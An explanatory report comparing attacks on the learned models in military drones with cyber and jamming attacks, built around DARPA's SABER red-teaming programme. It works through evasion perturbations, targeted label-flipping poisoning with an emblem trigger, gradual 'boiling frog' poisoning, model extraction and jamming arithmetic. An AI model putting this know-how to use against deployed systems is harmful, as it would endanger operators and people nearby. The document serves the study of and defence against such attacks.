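# Attacks on AI components compared with cyber and electronic-warfare effects on autonomous systems

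## Autonomous systems and the three ways to attack them

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless vehicle or a drone, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions with little direction from a person. Many of these machines depend on machine learning, in which a model is trained on examples rather than programmed with written rules. To build a model that recognises lorries from the air, engineers collect labelled pictures of lorries and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels.

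Besides shooting it down, an adversary can stop an autonomous system in three broad ways. A cyber operation breaks into its computers. Electronic warfare interferes with the signals it uses to navigate, sense and communicate. The newest method makes the learned model give a wrong answer while the computers and radios around it keep working as designed. Any of the three can keep a drone from finding what it was sent to find, and it may be hard to tell from the ground which one happened.

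### One drone, from camera to rotor

One example of an autonomous system is a small drone that flies over an area, finds vehicles with its camera and circles them. Work on its vehicle-detection model begins well before take-off. Developers collect aerial footage, store it in a database, and pay people to draw a box around every vehicle in thousands of frames. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calls this stage data conditioning and cites estimates that it takes up nearly 80% of the time spent building an AI application. A training program then runs each frame through the model, compares the model's boxes with the human ones, calculates a single number for the difference (the loss), and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower it. After many passes, the developers check the model on frames kept out of training. If it does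 well enough, deployment software copies the finished weights to the drone's onboard computer.

In flight the chain is shorter and much faster. The image sensor turns light into pixels. Inference software runs the pixels through the weights and produces a list of detections, each with a box, a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score such as 0.91. The planner in this example is an ordinary program with hand-written rules. When the score stays above a threshold for several frames, the planner estimates where the vehicle is and plots a circular route around it. Many times a second, the flight controller compares the drone's measured position, speed and tilt with those the route requires, and adjusts the rotor speeds to reduce the difference. It relies on gyroscopes and a satellite-navigation receiver, and takes nothing directly from the camera. A radio link carries commands up to the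 drone and video down. After the drone lands, the new footage goes into the database, and at some point the developers retrain the model.

The example is simple, but the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, has used a similar one. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), its solicitation for a programme on attacks against military AI, uses a multi-sensor drone with an object-detection model as an illustration. It describes the same kind of pipeline, in which systems gather and curate sensor data, update models, send them to a server or a device, and process live data in the field.

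Very little of the drone is learned. The table separates the parts that training produced from those that people wrote or built. Its last column marks the AI components, which are the parts that contain a learned model or directly serve one, including the model's training data, weights and inference software.

| Stage | What does the work | Learned? | AI component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Lens, image sensor, camera software | No | No, though its output feeds the detector |
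| Data storage | Database and human labellers | No | Yes, because it holds the training data |
| Training | Training program | The program is not; the weights it produces are | Yes |
| Deployment | Update software and a network | No | The weights in transit are; the network is not |
| Inference | Weights and the software that runs them | The weights are | Yes |
| Planning | Hand-written rules | No | No |
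| Flight control | Control software, gyroscopes, navigation receiver, motors | No | No |

The table would be different for other drones, since some also use a learned planner and some put a person between detection and action. Gadepally and colleagues treated this human step as a standard part of a military AI system, and observed in 2019 that most of the relevant military uses kept a human in the loop or supervising it. The drone here has no such check before it starts to circle, so a wrong detection goes straight to the planner, which has no other information about what is on the road.

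### Cyber operations and electronic warfare

Current US doctrine on cyber operations dates from December 2022. It is unclassified, but only holders of a Defense Department access card can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's public *Defense Primer* (2024) on the subject gives the main definition, which is that a cyberspace operation uses cyberspace capabilities chiefly to achieve objectives "in or through cyberspace". This is nearly circular, so its scope depends on the definition of cyberspace, which includes the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems, and embedded processors and controllers. The drone's flight computer is an embedded processor, so an intruder who corrupts its software conducts a cyber operation even if the drone never touches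 the internet.

Cyber operations include defending one's own networks, so not all of them are attacks. *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, cites the doctrinal test for a cyberspace attack. The action must noticeably degrade, disrupt or destroy something in cyberspace, or manipulate something there in a way that denies the enemy the use of something in the physical world. Grounding the drone by wiping its mission files would meet the test, as would altering the flight controller so that the aircraft drifts off course.

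Electronic warfare works on signals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), define it as military action that uses electromagnetic and directed energy to control the electromagnetic spectrum or to attack the enemy. They also renamed it "electromagnetic warfare", but DARPA and many others still use the older term. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on electronic warfare describes its three divisions as attack, protection of one's own access to the spectrum, and support, which means finding and cataloguing emissions.

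Two forms of electronic attack matter most for drones. Jamming puts enough noise on the right frequencies that the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the navigation satellites or its operator's commands. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A drone with a spoofed navigation signal computes the wrong position, and its flight controller, though working correctly, steers it to the wrong place. The Joint Chiefs do not define "spoofing". Their nearest term is "electromagnetic intrusion", the insertion of energy into transmission paths to deceive operators or cause confusion, which seems to have been written with human targets in mind. Neither attack, as described here, involves the vehicle detector, so the drone would be lost even if the detector were flawless.

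DARPA wrote its own, narrower definitions for SABER. It defines cyber as the digital environment in which computer networks exchange and manipulate information, and does not mention embedded processors. It defines electronic warfare as the use of directed energy to control the electromagnetic environment or to degrade sensing instruments. Singling out sensors makes sense in a programme about models that depend on sensor data. The term "directed energy" is less apt, because the Joint Chiefs reserve it for technologies that produce a concentrated beam. On that reading, the definition would exclude an ordinary jammer that radiates in every direction, which DARPA can hardly have intended. The joint definitions are the safer guide for the drone, since they plainly cover both its flight computer and its radio link.

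No set of definitions will fully separate cyber from electronic warfare. A drone's command link is both a radio signal and a data connection, so an attack on it can look like either. Olson and colleagues reviewed the doctrine and a series of worked examples and concluded that drawing a sharp line between electromagnetic attack and offensive cyber operations is impractical.

### Attacks on the learned part

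Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the field's reference vocabulary in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

- Evasion changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output, as when a pattern on a lorry's roof leads the drone's detector to report an empty road.
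- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the weights so that the resulting model misbehaves, as when false labels in the footage database produce a detector that misses one type of lorry.
- Model extraction obtains details of a model's weights or architecture without permission, which leaves the drone flying normally but gives the adversary something to study.

Evasion happens after deployment and poisoning during training, so the defender has to watch different places at different times. Extraction, unlike the other two, does no damage to the drone by itself. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a privacy attack, along with attacks that recover a model's training data. It matters militarily because an attacker who knows the model's inner workings can design stronger attacks than one who has to guess.

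According to NIST, many AI systems are open both to attacks on the learning and to traditional attacks, such as those on the platform that a model runs on. NIST's taxonomy covers the first kind and leaves the second to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. That is a reasonable division for a taxonomy, but it leaves out how an attacker on a battlefield would gain access to the model or its data. The classification starts from a capability that the attacker already has, such as control over some training data or the ability to submit queries to the model, and works out which attacks become possible. For a drone with a guarded database and an encrypted link, gaining that capability may be the harder half of the problem.

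### Why the question arose

DARPA made this complaint about the research literature as a whole. Its programme page, *SABER*, traces the problem back to 2014 or earlier, when researchers showed that they could manipulate an AI system if they controlled its input. Later work added poisoning, printed patches that fool a camera-based model, and model stealing. Much of this work took place in conditions that favour the attacker. In the solicitation, DARPA objects that researchers often assume direct access to a model's inputs and complete knowledge of its weights, and that they test on single pieces of data that they fully control. Someone attacking a real drone has no direct access to the model's inputs, does not know its weights, and cannot fully control the data it receives. The light and the weather change, the drone and the lorry both move, the distance and viewing angle shift from frame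 to frame, and the camera's own processing alters the picture before it reaches the detector.

DARPA concludes from this that published results give an upper bound on how well such attacks work, and that nobody knows how close to the bound an attack would come in practice. The first conclusion is open to question, because a laboratory success rate may well be a ceiling for a given attack used alone but is not obviously one for an adversary who combines methods, for instance by stealing a model's weights through a break-in and then designing a pattern to suit them. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, made nearly this point in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), where he said the combination of methods had not been fully explored.

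The two agencies also appear to disagree about whether these attacks have been demonstrated in practice, though both can be right because they apply different standards. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", and mention altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. DARPA says that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". An experiment with a real car is a real-world demonstration, but the experimenter usually doesn't have to overcome the owner's efforts to prevent access. DARPA's standard is a military system in contested conditions, where the attacker starts without access to the system's pipeline, and by that standard the agency calls the risks "largely unknown".

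The Defense Department had well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity under operational conditions, but DARPA wrote in March 2025 that it had no equivalent for the security of AI. According to DARPA, testers lacked a developed capability for assessing deployed systems, tools for delivering an attack through many different routes, and model procedures to follow. DARPA was advertising a programme to fill these gaps, so its account calls for some caution. Its claim was also limited to deployed military systems, and it did not say that nobody had ever tested an AI model against an adversary.

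SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to supply the missing routine. It aims to build an exemplary AI red team, a group authorised to imitate an adversary in order to find weaknesses, and to equip it to assess autonomous ground vehicles and helicopter-type drones that could enter service within one to three years. The programme has a single 24-month phase with two series of field exercises, and its solicitation separates the effect of an attack from the vector that delivers it. It concentrates on discriminative models, which classify or detect rather than generate content, because DARPA expects these to be widespread in near-term military systems. This focus covers the vehicle detector but not, for example, a language model that chose a drone's route. DARPA planned several contracts for attack techniques and one for combining them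 into a toolkit. The contracts awarded in 2026 include one to BAE Systems for $3,888,370, dated 1 February in the notice reprinted as SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Another is a two-year, $4 million contract announced in May by the software company Kitware (2026), which is developing physical-world attacks with Scientific Systems Company, a specialist in autonomous systems. If the 24 months run from about the date of the BAE award, the programme will finish early in 2028.

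## What each kind of attack exploits

### Flaws and stolen passwords

The computers on a drone run under rules about who may do what, known as a security policy. For instance, only the operator may send a new route, and only the manufacturer may replace the flight software. A cyber attack works by getting round these rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of AI and security specialists, adopts a standard definition of a vulnerability: a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Vulnerabilities include defects in the code, poor design decisions, wrong settings, and bad interactions between two sound systems.

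Suppose the drone's radio software sets aside memory for a 100-character message but never checks the length of what arrives. A longer message spills into neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction, the sender may be able to choose what the processor does next. Modern processors and compilers make this harder, but the hardware still executes an intruder's instructions as reliably as the manufacturer's. The attack depends on one missing check, and adding it removes that flaw from every drone that receives the update.

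A cyber attack can exploit a flaw such as a missing check to make software run instructions it should never have accepted. It can also make software do something ordinary for a person with no right to ask. When a thief enters a stolen password, the software matches it to its records and opens the session, just as its designers intended. The thief has broken only the rule about who may use that session.

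### The arithmetic of jamming

Jamming exploits the fact that a radio receiver collects whatever energy reaches its antenna in its frequency band, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw or a password. The receiver can recover the wanted signal only if that signal is strong enough compared with everything else. *Turning Threat into Opportunity* (2025), a modelling study of a radio link under attack from a drone, expresses this comparison as the received signal power divided by the sum of the jamming power and the background noise. When the jamming is much stronger than the noise, engineers can ignore the noise and use the simpler jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S).

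In free space, with nothing to block or reflect the waves, a transmitter's power spreads over the surface of a growing sphere. The area of a sphere is 4πd², so at ten times the distance each square metre receives a hundredth of the power. The same rule governs the jammer and the legitimate sender. If the receiving antenna treats both alike, dividing one received power by the other cancels everything they share and leaves:

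J/S = (Eⱼ / Eₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

Here E is a transmitter's effective radiated power (its power multiplied by its antenna's gain), and d is its distance from the receiver. Gain measures how well the antenna concentrates energy towards the receiver. The subscripts stand for jammer and sender.

Suppose the drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer, and the operator and jammer use identical transmitters and antennas. Because received power falls with the square of distance in free space, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10², or 100, times stronger than the operator's. That is 20 dB, since decibels are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio. The operator's command still arrives at its usual strength but makes up only about 1% of the power the receiver picks up.

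The operator would have to come within 1 km of the drone to match the jammer. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) calls this the parity distance. At any shorter distance, the operator's signal is stronger and can "burn through" the jamming. The operator can try to move closer, but a GPS satellite has to stay in its orbit, about 20,000 km up. A jammer 1 km from the drone would have an advantage of about 86 dB over a satellite with the same effective power.

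The ratio applies to one receiver at a time. In the example, the drone is 10 km from the operator, and the jammer is between 9 and 11 km from the operator, depending on which side of the drone it is on. If the drone's transmitter is as strong as the jammer, their signals reach the operator within 1 dB of each other in strength. The operator might therefore keep receiving video from a drone that no longer receives commands.

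Real links differ from the formula, sometimes by a lot. One reason is that only the jamming power inside the receiver's band counts. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) gives an example in which a jammer spreads 500 watts over 200 MHz and a receiver 3 MHz wide takes in the equivalent of 7.5 watts. The same loss would cut the drone's 20 dB to about 2 dB.

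Terrain can shift the result the other way. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024), a study of how drones can find jammers, replaces the square in the distance law with an adjustable exponent and adds a random term for obstacles, terrain and weather. An exponent of 2 gives the free-space result. Warrington uses 4 for radios close to the ground, where the wave reflected from the earth partly cancels the direct one. With that exponent and antennas of equal height, the drone's distances would give 40 dB instead of 20. In his example, the signal from a slightly more powerful jammer 4 km from a receiver was about 3 dB stronger than the signal from a radio 3 km away, and the radio had to move to within about 2.5 km to match it. A drone well above the ground is usually closer to the free-space case.

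Whether a given jamming-to-signal ratio disrupts a link also depends on the receiver. *Engineering Manual For the Jammer Effectiveness Model* (DeMinco, 1995) documents a US government program that the Army used to evaluate electronic warfare. The program takes the largest jamming-to-signal ratio at which a particular receiver still works and adds it, in decibels, to the power of the wanted signal. Jamming succeeds if its power is above that level, though the program classes the link as marginal within 3 dB on either side. The 20 dB in the example shows which signal is stronger at the drone's antenna, which is usually but not always enough to predict whether jamming will succeed.

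Spoofing depends less on overpowering the real signal than on having the right form, though the forged signal still has to be strong enough for the receiver to use. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division describes the ideal deceptive signal against a radar as one that matches the receiver as well as the real signal does, so none of its power is wasted outside the receiver's band.

### Evasion and the linear classifier

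An evasion attack leaves the code and the signals intact and exploits the function that the model learned in training.

A linear classifier, one of the simplest learned models, shows how this works. It multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. A positive score means "vehicle" and a negative score means "no vehicle". A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10,000 inputs, each a brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a frame with a lorry in it scores +0.5.

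An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. On a camera with 256 brightness levels, this is a change of two or three levels, which few people would notice. Each pixel's contribution to the score falls by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Over 10,000 pixels, the score falls by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier reports an empty road.

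If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, each product still changes by 0.0001, but about half rise and half fall, so the changes nearly cancel. The typical remainder is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(10,000 × 0.0001²) = 0.01. Random noise therefore leaves the score at around 0.49 to 0.51. A drop to zero would be a deviation of 50 standard deviations, which for practical purposes never happens.

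With n inputs, weights of size m and a change of size ε to each input, coordinated changes move the score by εmn, while random ones typically move it by εm√n. Coordinated changes therefore have about √n times the effect, which is a factor of 10 for 100 inputs, 100 for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 for a million. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the expression εmn and also points out that noise with an average of zero has, on average, no effect on the score. This is why a detector can pass every test in rain, haze and sensor noise and still fail against a coordinated change smaller than any of them.

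The gap reaches its maximum, the square root, only when the weights are equal in size. Otherwise, it is the sum of their sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If a single pixel carries nearly all the weight, the gap shrinks to about 1, because coordinating changes to the other pixels adds almost nothing.

Not every picture is vulnerable either. A lorry that scored +5 in the example would still score +4 after the attack. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's answer is just over the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). In the example that length is 1, so flipping a score of 0.5 takes a change just over 0.5 long, or 0.005 per pixel. The textbook also notes that a flipped answer is an error only if the correct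 answer stays the same, so changing a picture of a lorry into a picture of an empty road does not fool the classifier.

Experiments with real linear classifiers fit this account, though the changes were not always tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% wrong. After they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction, it got 99% wrong. People can still read the altered digits, but they can see the alteration. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculated that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as a worst-case change to do the same harm. This figure is a cautious lower limit, since the square root of 2,500 is 50.

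Even partial knowledge of a model helps an attacker considerably. The attacker in the example needs only the signs of the weights, and not all of them. If the attacker guesses the sign correctly for 60% of the pixels, 6,000 changes lower the score and 4,000 raise it, for a net drop of 0.2, which is still twenty times the effect of noise.

### What changes for deep networks

The detector on a modern drone is a deep network, which passes the picture through many layers, and no pixel has a fixed weight. The nearest equivalent to a weight is the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. It differs from one picture to the next, so it changes as the attacker alters the picture.

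Goodfellow and colleagues used the signs of the gradient in place of the signs of a linear classifier's weights. They reasoned that designers build networks to behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, so an attack on a linear model should work on them too. On handwritten digits, with the same change of a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, a change of 0.1 gave another network an error rate of 87.15%. These networks were small by present standards, but the experiment showed that an attack designed for linear models also works on models that aren't linear.

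The linear explanation for why the attack works is more doubtful. Many deep networks consist of very many linear pieces joined at kinks. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lay on different pieces, and that the networks bent much more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. It concluded that the explanation rests on a false assumption. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported some experimental support for the linear explanation, but noted that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples.

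That paper also reviews a rival explanation. Training data contains faint patterns that are associated with particular classes, although people can't see them or wouldn't think them relevant. A model learns to use these patterns because they help it classify correctly, and an attacker inserts one that belongs to the wrong class. In support of this explanation, researchers have trained a classifier entirely on pictures altered to fool another model, and it still learned to tell the classes apart. If this explanation is right, part of the weakness comes from the data, and a model with a different design but the same training pictures may well share it.

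The square-root gap has held up better than the linear explanation. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible pictures where a model's answer switches. They proved that if the boundary does not curve much, random noise has to be about √n times as large as the smallest worst-case change to switch the answer. They also found that leading image networks of the time fitted this prediction closely.

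A network can have a flat boundary and still bend sharply in the direction of an attack. For example, suppose a network adds up the weighted pixels and feeds the total through a crooked curve that crosses zero once, which makes the boundary flat. Moving in the worst direction changes the total quickly and runs through many of the curve's bends, while moving in a random direction hardly changes the total and meets few of them. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that evidence against the linear explanation need not be evidence against the gap.

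Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can change the picture only along a randomly chosen set of directions but can pick the worst change among them. With 100 such directions in a picture of 10,000 pixels, the change has to be about ten times the minimum, compared with 100 times for pure noise. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions thus keeps much of the advantage. The result does not transfer directly to a printed patch that covers 1% of the picture, because the random directions in the proof spread over every pixel.

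### Poisoning and extraction

The linear classifier can also show how poisoning works. Suppose its developers train it with a very simple rule. They collect equal numbers of frames with and without vehicles, and set each pixel's weight to its average brightness in the frames with vehicles minus its average brightness in those without. They put the dividing line halfway between the two groups' averages.

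If careless labellers swap 10% of the labels at random in each group, every weight shrinks by about 20% but the dividing line stays where it was, so the classifier gives nearly the same answers as before. An attacker who chooses which labels to swap can have a larger effect with fewer swaps. Suppose 1% of the vehicle frames show lorries with a white emblem, which covers 400 pixels that are black in every other frame. With correct labels, training gives each of those pixels a weight of +0.01, so the emblem adds about 4 to a lorry's score. If the attacker relabels those frames as "no vehicle", which changes half a percent of all the labels, the weights become about −0.01 and the emblem subtracts about 4 instead. Frames without the emblem score almost as they did before, so a test that doesn't include the emblem won't reveal the attack.

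Deep networks learn by a more elaborate rule, but they too learn what a vehicle is from the labels. Tampering at the collection stage carries through to every later stage, according to *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020). The paper came from a US defence working group that included Nathaniel Bastian, who now manages SABER. It also describes a slower method, the "boiling frog" attack, against models that learn what is normal and raise an alarm at anything else. The attacker feeds such a model slightly odder data at each round of retraining, never odd enough to set off the alarm, until it accepts hostile activity as normal. This works only if the model keeps learning from data that outsiders can influence, which could be true of a drone whose developers retrain it on footage from its own missions.

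Extraction exploits the information that a model's answers contain about its weights. The linear classifier has 10,000 weights and one constant. If it returns exact scores, each query gives one equation, and 10,001 suitably different queries determine the whole model. If it returns only "vehicle" or "no vehicle", each answer contains far less information, so the attacker needs more queries. A drone in flight doesn't answer its enemies' queries, so an attacker might have to steal the weights or study a captured machine.

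An attacker can rarely solve for a deep network this exactly, but may not need to. Shipp and colleagues mention that attackers can build an approximate copy of a model and use it for further analysis. A guess that got only 60% of the signs right was useful against the linear classifier, and a rough copy can serve the same purpose. Even a model that the attacker trained independently may work, because of a property called transferability, which Alhajjar (2022) describes in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions*. An input designed to confuse one model can also confuse another, so an attacker with no access to the target can work on a substitute.

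An attack developed on a substitute network usually works less well against the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues made altered digits using a network they had trained to resist attack, then tried them on an ordinary one. The ordinary network got 40.9% of them wrong, compared with 89.4% of digits made directly for that kind of network. Both networks had learned from the same pictures, which probably helped the attack.

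### The three kinds compared

The table shows the usual case for each kind of attack, but every row has exceptions, some of which matter a great deal in practice.

| | Cyber attack | Jamming | Attack on the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | A flaw in the software, or a stolen credential | The receiver's need for a strong enough signal | The function the model learned (evasion) or its dependence on data (poisoning) |
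| What the attacker must know | The software and its flaw, or a password | The frequency band and roughly where the receiver is | Roughly how the model responds to its input, or where its training data comes from |
| What the operator sees | Anything from nothing at all to a dead machine | A lost link or a lost position | Healthy equipment and a wrong answer |
| How long the effect lasts | Until someone removes the intruder's changes | While the jammer transmits from close enough | Evasion: while the altered object is in view. Poisoning: until developers retrain on clean data |
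| Whether a repair removes the cause | Usually | No, because nothing is broken | Evasion: seldom completely. Poisoning: yes, if developers find the bad data |

The jamming column describes a one-way radio link. Spoofing exploits the receiver's inability to recognise a forged signal. A radar signal has to travel to the target and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the target's distance, while jamming travels one way and weakens only with the square of distance. For attacks on models, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has exploited anything. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person wearing sunglasses, who makes face recognition less reliable but may not intend to.

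Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the target. A thief with a working password may understand nothing about the software behind it. A jammer that doesn't know the frequency can cover a wide band, which wastes power as described above, or can listen first. Warrington describes reactive jammers that transmit only when they sense a signal they are meant to block. For evasion, the most useful knowledge is of the target model, but a substitute model can replace much of it. An attacker who poisons the data before training can't know the weights, since they don't exist yet.

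**What the operator sees.** *Turning Threat into Opportunity* assumes that a transmitter can reliably detect that someone is jamming the link, though not how strongly. To a person at a screen, however, jamming may look much like a weak signal or a broken antenna. When only one direction of the link fails, the operator may see good video from a drone that ignores commands. Under spoofing, the display may look normal. In an evasion attack, the equipment gives no warning that the model's answer is wrong. The model's own confidence score may not help either, since it was 97.6% for the wrong answer in the digit experiment. But an operator who is watching the video could notice a lorry that the detector has missed.

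Attacks differ in how long they last. The damage can outlast the effect, as when a drone crashes during a minute of jamming. Some intrusions exist only in working memory and disappear when the computer restarts. An evasion attack can last for months if it uses a pattern painted on a roof, although the pattern affects only machines whose sensors detect it. The attack can also stop working without anyone having noticed it. Musser and colleagues observe that when developers continually update a model with new data, a particular weakness may be short-lived, and attacks and fixes may not carry over to the next version.

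**Whether a repair removes the cause.** A software update can't always remove a flaw in the hardware or basic design, and changing a stolen password doesn't undo changes the thief has already made. Better receivers can tolerate more jamming, but signals still weaken with distance. Retraining makes evasion less effective but doesn't eliminate it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on altered digits, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive, or even infeasible, and may make a model worse on ordinary inputs, though errors on ordinary digits fell slightly in the digit experiments. Extraction is the only case where no repair can restore what the defender has lost. The developers can replace a stolen model, but if they train the new one on the same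 footage, attacks designed using the old one may still work.

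## Separating the effect of an attack from the means of delivery

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to enter the drone's footage database and relabels the lorries that carry a white emblem. This is both a cyber attack and a poisoning attack, and a list of three kinds of attack gives no way to choose between the names. For SABER, DARPA separates what an attack does to the system from how the attacker delivers it. Here the delivery is cyber and the effect is poisoning, because the model has learned something false, so both names are correct.

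### SABER's definitions

In its solicitation, DARPA defines an AI attack effect as a result of an attack that lets an adversary manipulate an AI-enabled system's output and so degrades or denies the system's operation. An AI attack vector is "a method by which an AI attack effect is caused". DARPA gives three examples: changing the physical surroundings so that the AI makes errors, altering a model's weights by cyber means, and using electronic warfare on the sensors that feed a model. An AI kill chain is a sequence of steps that uses one or more vectors to produce the effect.

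If a pattern painted on a lorry's roof hides the lorry from a drone's detector, the pattern is the vector, and the effect is that the drone flies past without circling. If the attacker first stole the detector's weights to design the pattern, the theft and the painting are two steps in one kill chain, but the theft has no AI attack effect of its own.

In its solicitation, DARPA uses "AI attack vector" in two senses. The formal definition covers any means of attack. Later, DARPA uses the phrase only for "AI-informed" attacks, apparently those that draw on knowledge of how models fail. It contrasts these with cyber and electronic vectors. The broad sense is more useful because it gives every means of delivery the same name.

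A bigger difficulty is that the definition of the effect covers more than DARPA wants. The solicitation defines an AI-enabled battlefield system as a military system with at least one critical component that depends on AI. The output of such a system presumably includes its movements, so an intruder who takes over the steering of a driverless lorry manipulates its output and degrades its operation, even if its learned models make no mistakes. Read literally, the definition covers this case, and only a separate rule about the programme's scope excludes it.

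DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) refers a prospective bidder who asked for the precise definition back to the solicitation (answer 48). Answer 41 supplies the condition missing from the formal definition. Asked how an AI effect differs from traditional cyber and electronic-warfare effects, DARPA described AI attack effects as "attacks against AI components of the system pipeline" and added that cyber and electronic vectors could provide the access and delivery.

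The solicitation does not define "AI component", although the scope of the programme depends on the term. Its definition of AI doesn't help much, since it covers any algorithm that interprets data to inform a decision and does not mention learning. The drone's hand-written planner, which turns detections into a route, would arguably count as AI. DARPA probably did not intend this, because the same definition says that SABER will focus on discriminative models.

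### The two-by-two table

At a briefing for bidders in March 2025, DARPA presented the distinction as a table with two kinds of vector and two kinds of effect. The version below keeps DARPA's four labels and adds an example of each.

| | Cyber or EW vector | AI vector |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attack effect** | *Cyber/EW attacks on AI-enabled systems.* An intruder relabels lorries in the footage database, and the retrained detector misses them. **In scope** | *AI-informed attacks on AI-enabled systems.* An attacker uses a substitute model to design a roof pattern that the drone's detector misses. **In scope** |
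| **Cyber or EW effect** | *Traditional cyber/EW attacks.* A jammer cuts the drone's command link. **Out of scope** | *AI-assisted cyber/EW attacks.* An attacker uses a language model to find a flaw in the drone's radio software, then wipes the mission files. **Out of scope** |

Everything in the top row is in scope and everything in the bottom row is out. The column makes no difference.

The AI column mixes the attacker's knowledge of how learned models fail, in the top row, with the use of AI as a tool in an ordinary attack, in the bottom row. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of research on such tools, points out a similar ambiguity in "AI red teaming", which can mean a company's search for weaknesses in its own systems or the use of AI to carry out attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can now support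 attackers at several steps of a cyberattack. Under DARPA's scheme, using AI in this way doesn't make a break-in an attack on AI.

An attack on an AI component still counts as one when the attacker uses AI to carry it out. If an attacker breaks in with the help of a language model and then alters the detector's weights, the attack belongs in the top row. Its column is less clear, since DARPA's slide lists AI-assisted attacks under the AI vector, while the solicitation groups them with cyber and electronic attacks. The choice of column doesn't affect whether the attack is in scope.

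The table also has no column for purely physical means. The roof pattern in the example is a physical object, but it fits under "AI" because the attacker used a model to design it. A crew might instead tie branches to a lorry, adjusting them by trial and error until the detector misses it, although a person can still see what it is. This attack belongs in the top row but fits no column, because the crew used no cyber, electronic or AI technique.

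The gap is almost certainly a simplification for the slide. DARPA's acronym for the techniques it wants is PACE, for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. Kitware's work under SABER is on physical-world attacks. The solicitation also invites methods that fit none of the four categories.

Adding a physical column would fix the top row but not the bottom one, because a soldier who cuts the drone's antenna causes neither a cyber nor an electronic-warfare effect. The bottom row would need a broader name, such as "effects that do not work through a learned model".

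### What DARPA ruled in and out

The solicitation gives three examples. Using cyber means to extract a model's weights, to improve a later AI attack, is in scope. Using cyber means to alter the weights or the sensor input so that the vehicle steers differently is also in scope. Manipulating the steering directly, without attacking any AI component, is out of scope.

In both steering examples, the same intruder could use the same stolen password to send the vehicle into the same ditch. In one, the intruder alters the weights of the model that classifies terrain, so the model labels the ditch as flat ground and the planner drives into it. In the other, the intruder sends a command to the wheels. DARPA does not argue for the distinction at this point, but SABER's stated focus on "vulnerabilities unique to the use of AI" explains it, because an intruder could also command the wheels of a remote-controlled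 lorry with no learned parts.

DARPA's plan for the ground-vehicle exercise makes the same division. The red team aims to reduce the vehicle's average speed by degrading its AI-based perception. The slides list localisation (working out where the vehicle is) and classification of the surroundings among the direct targets, and vehicle controls and speed as indirect targets.

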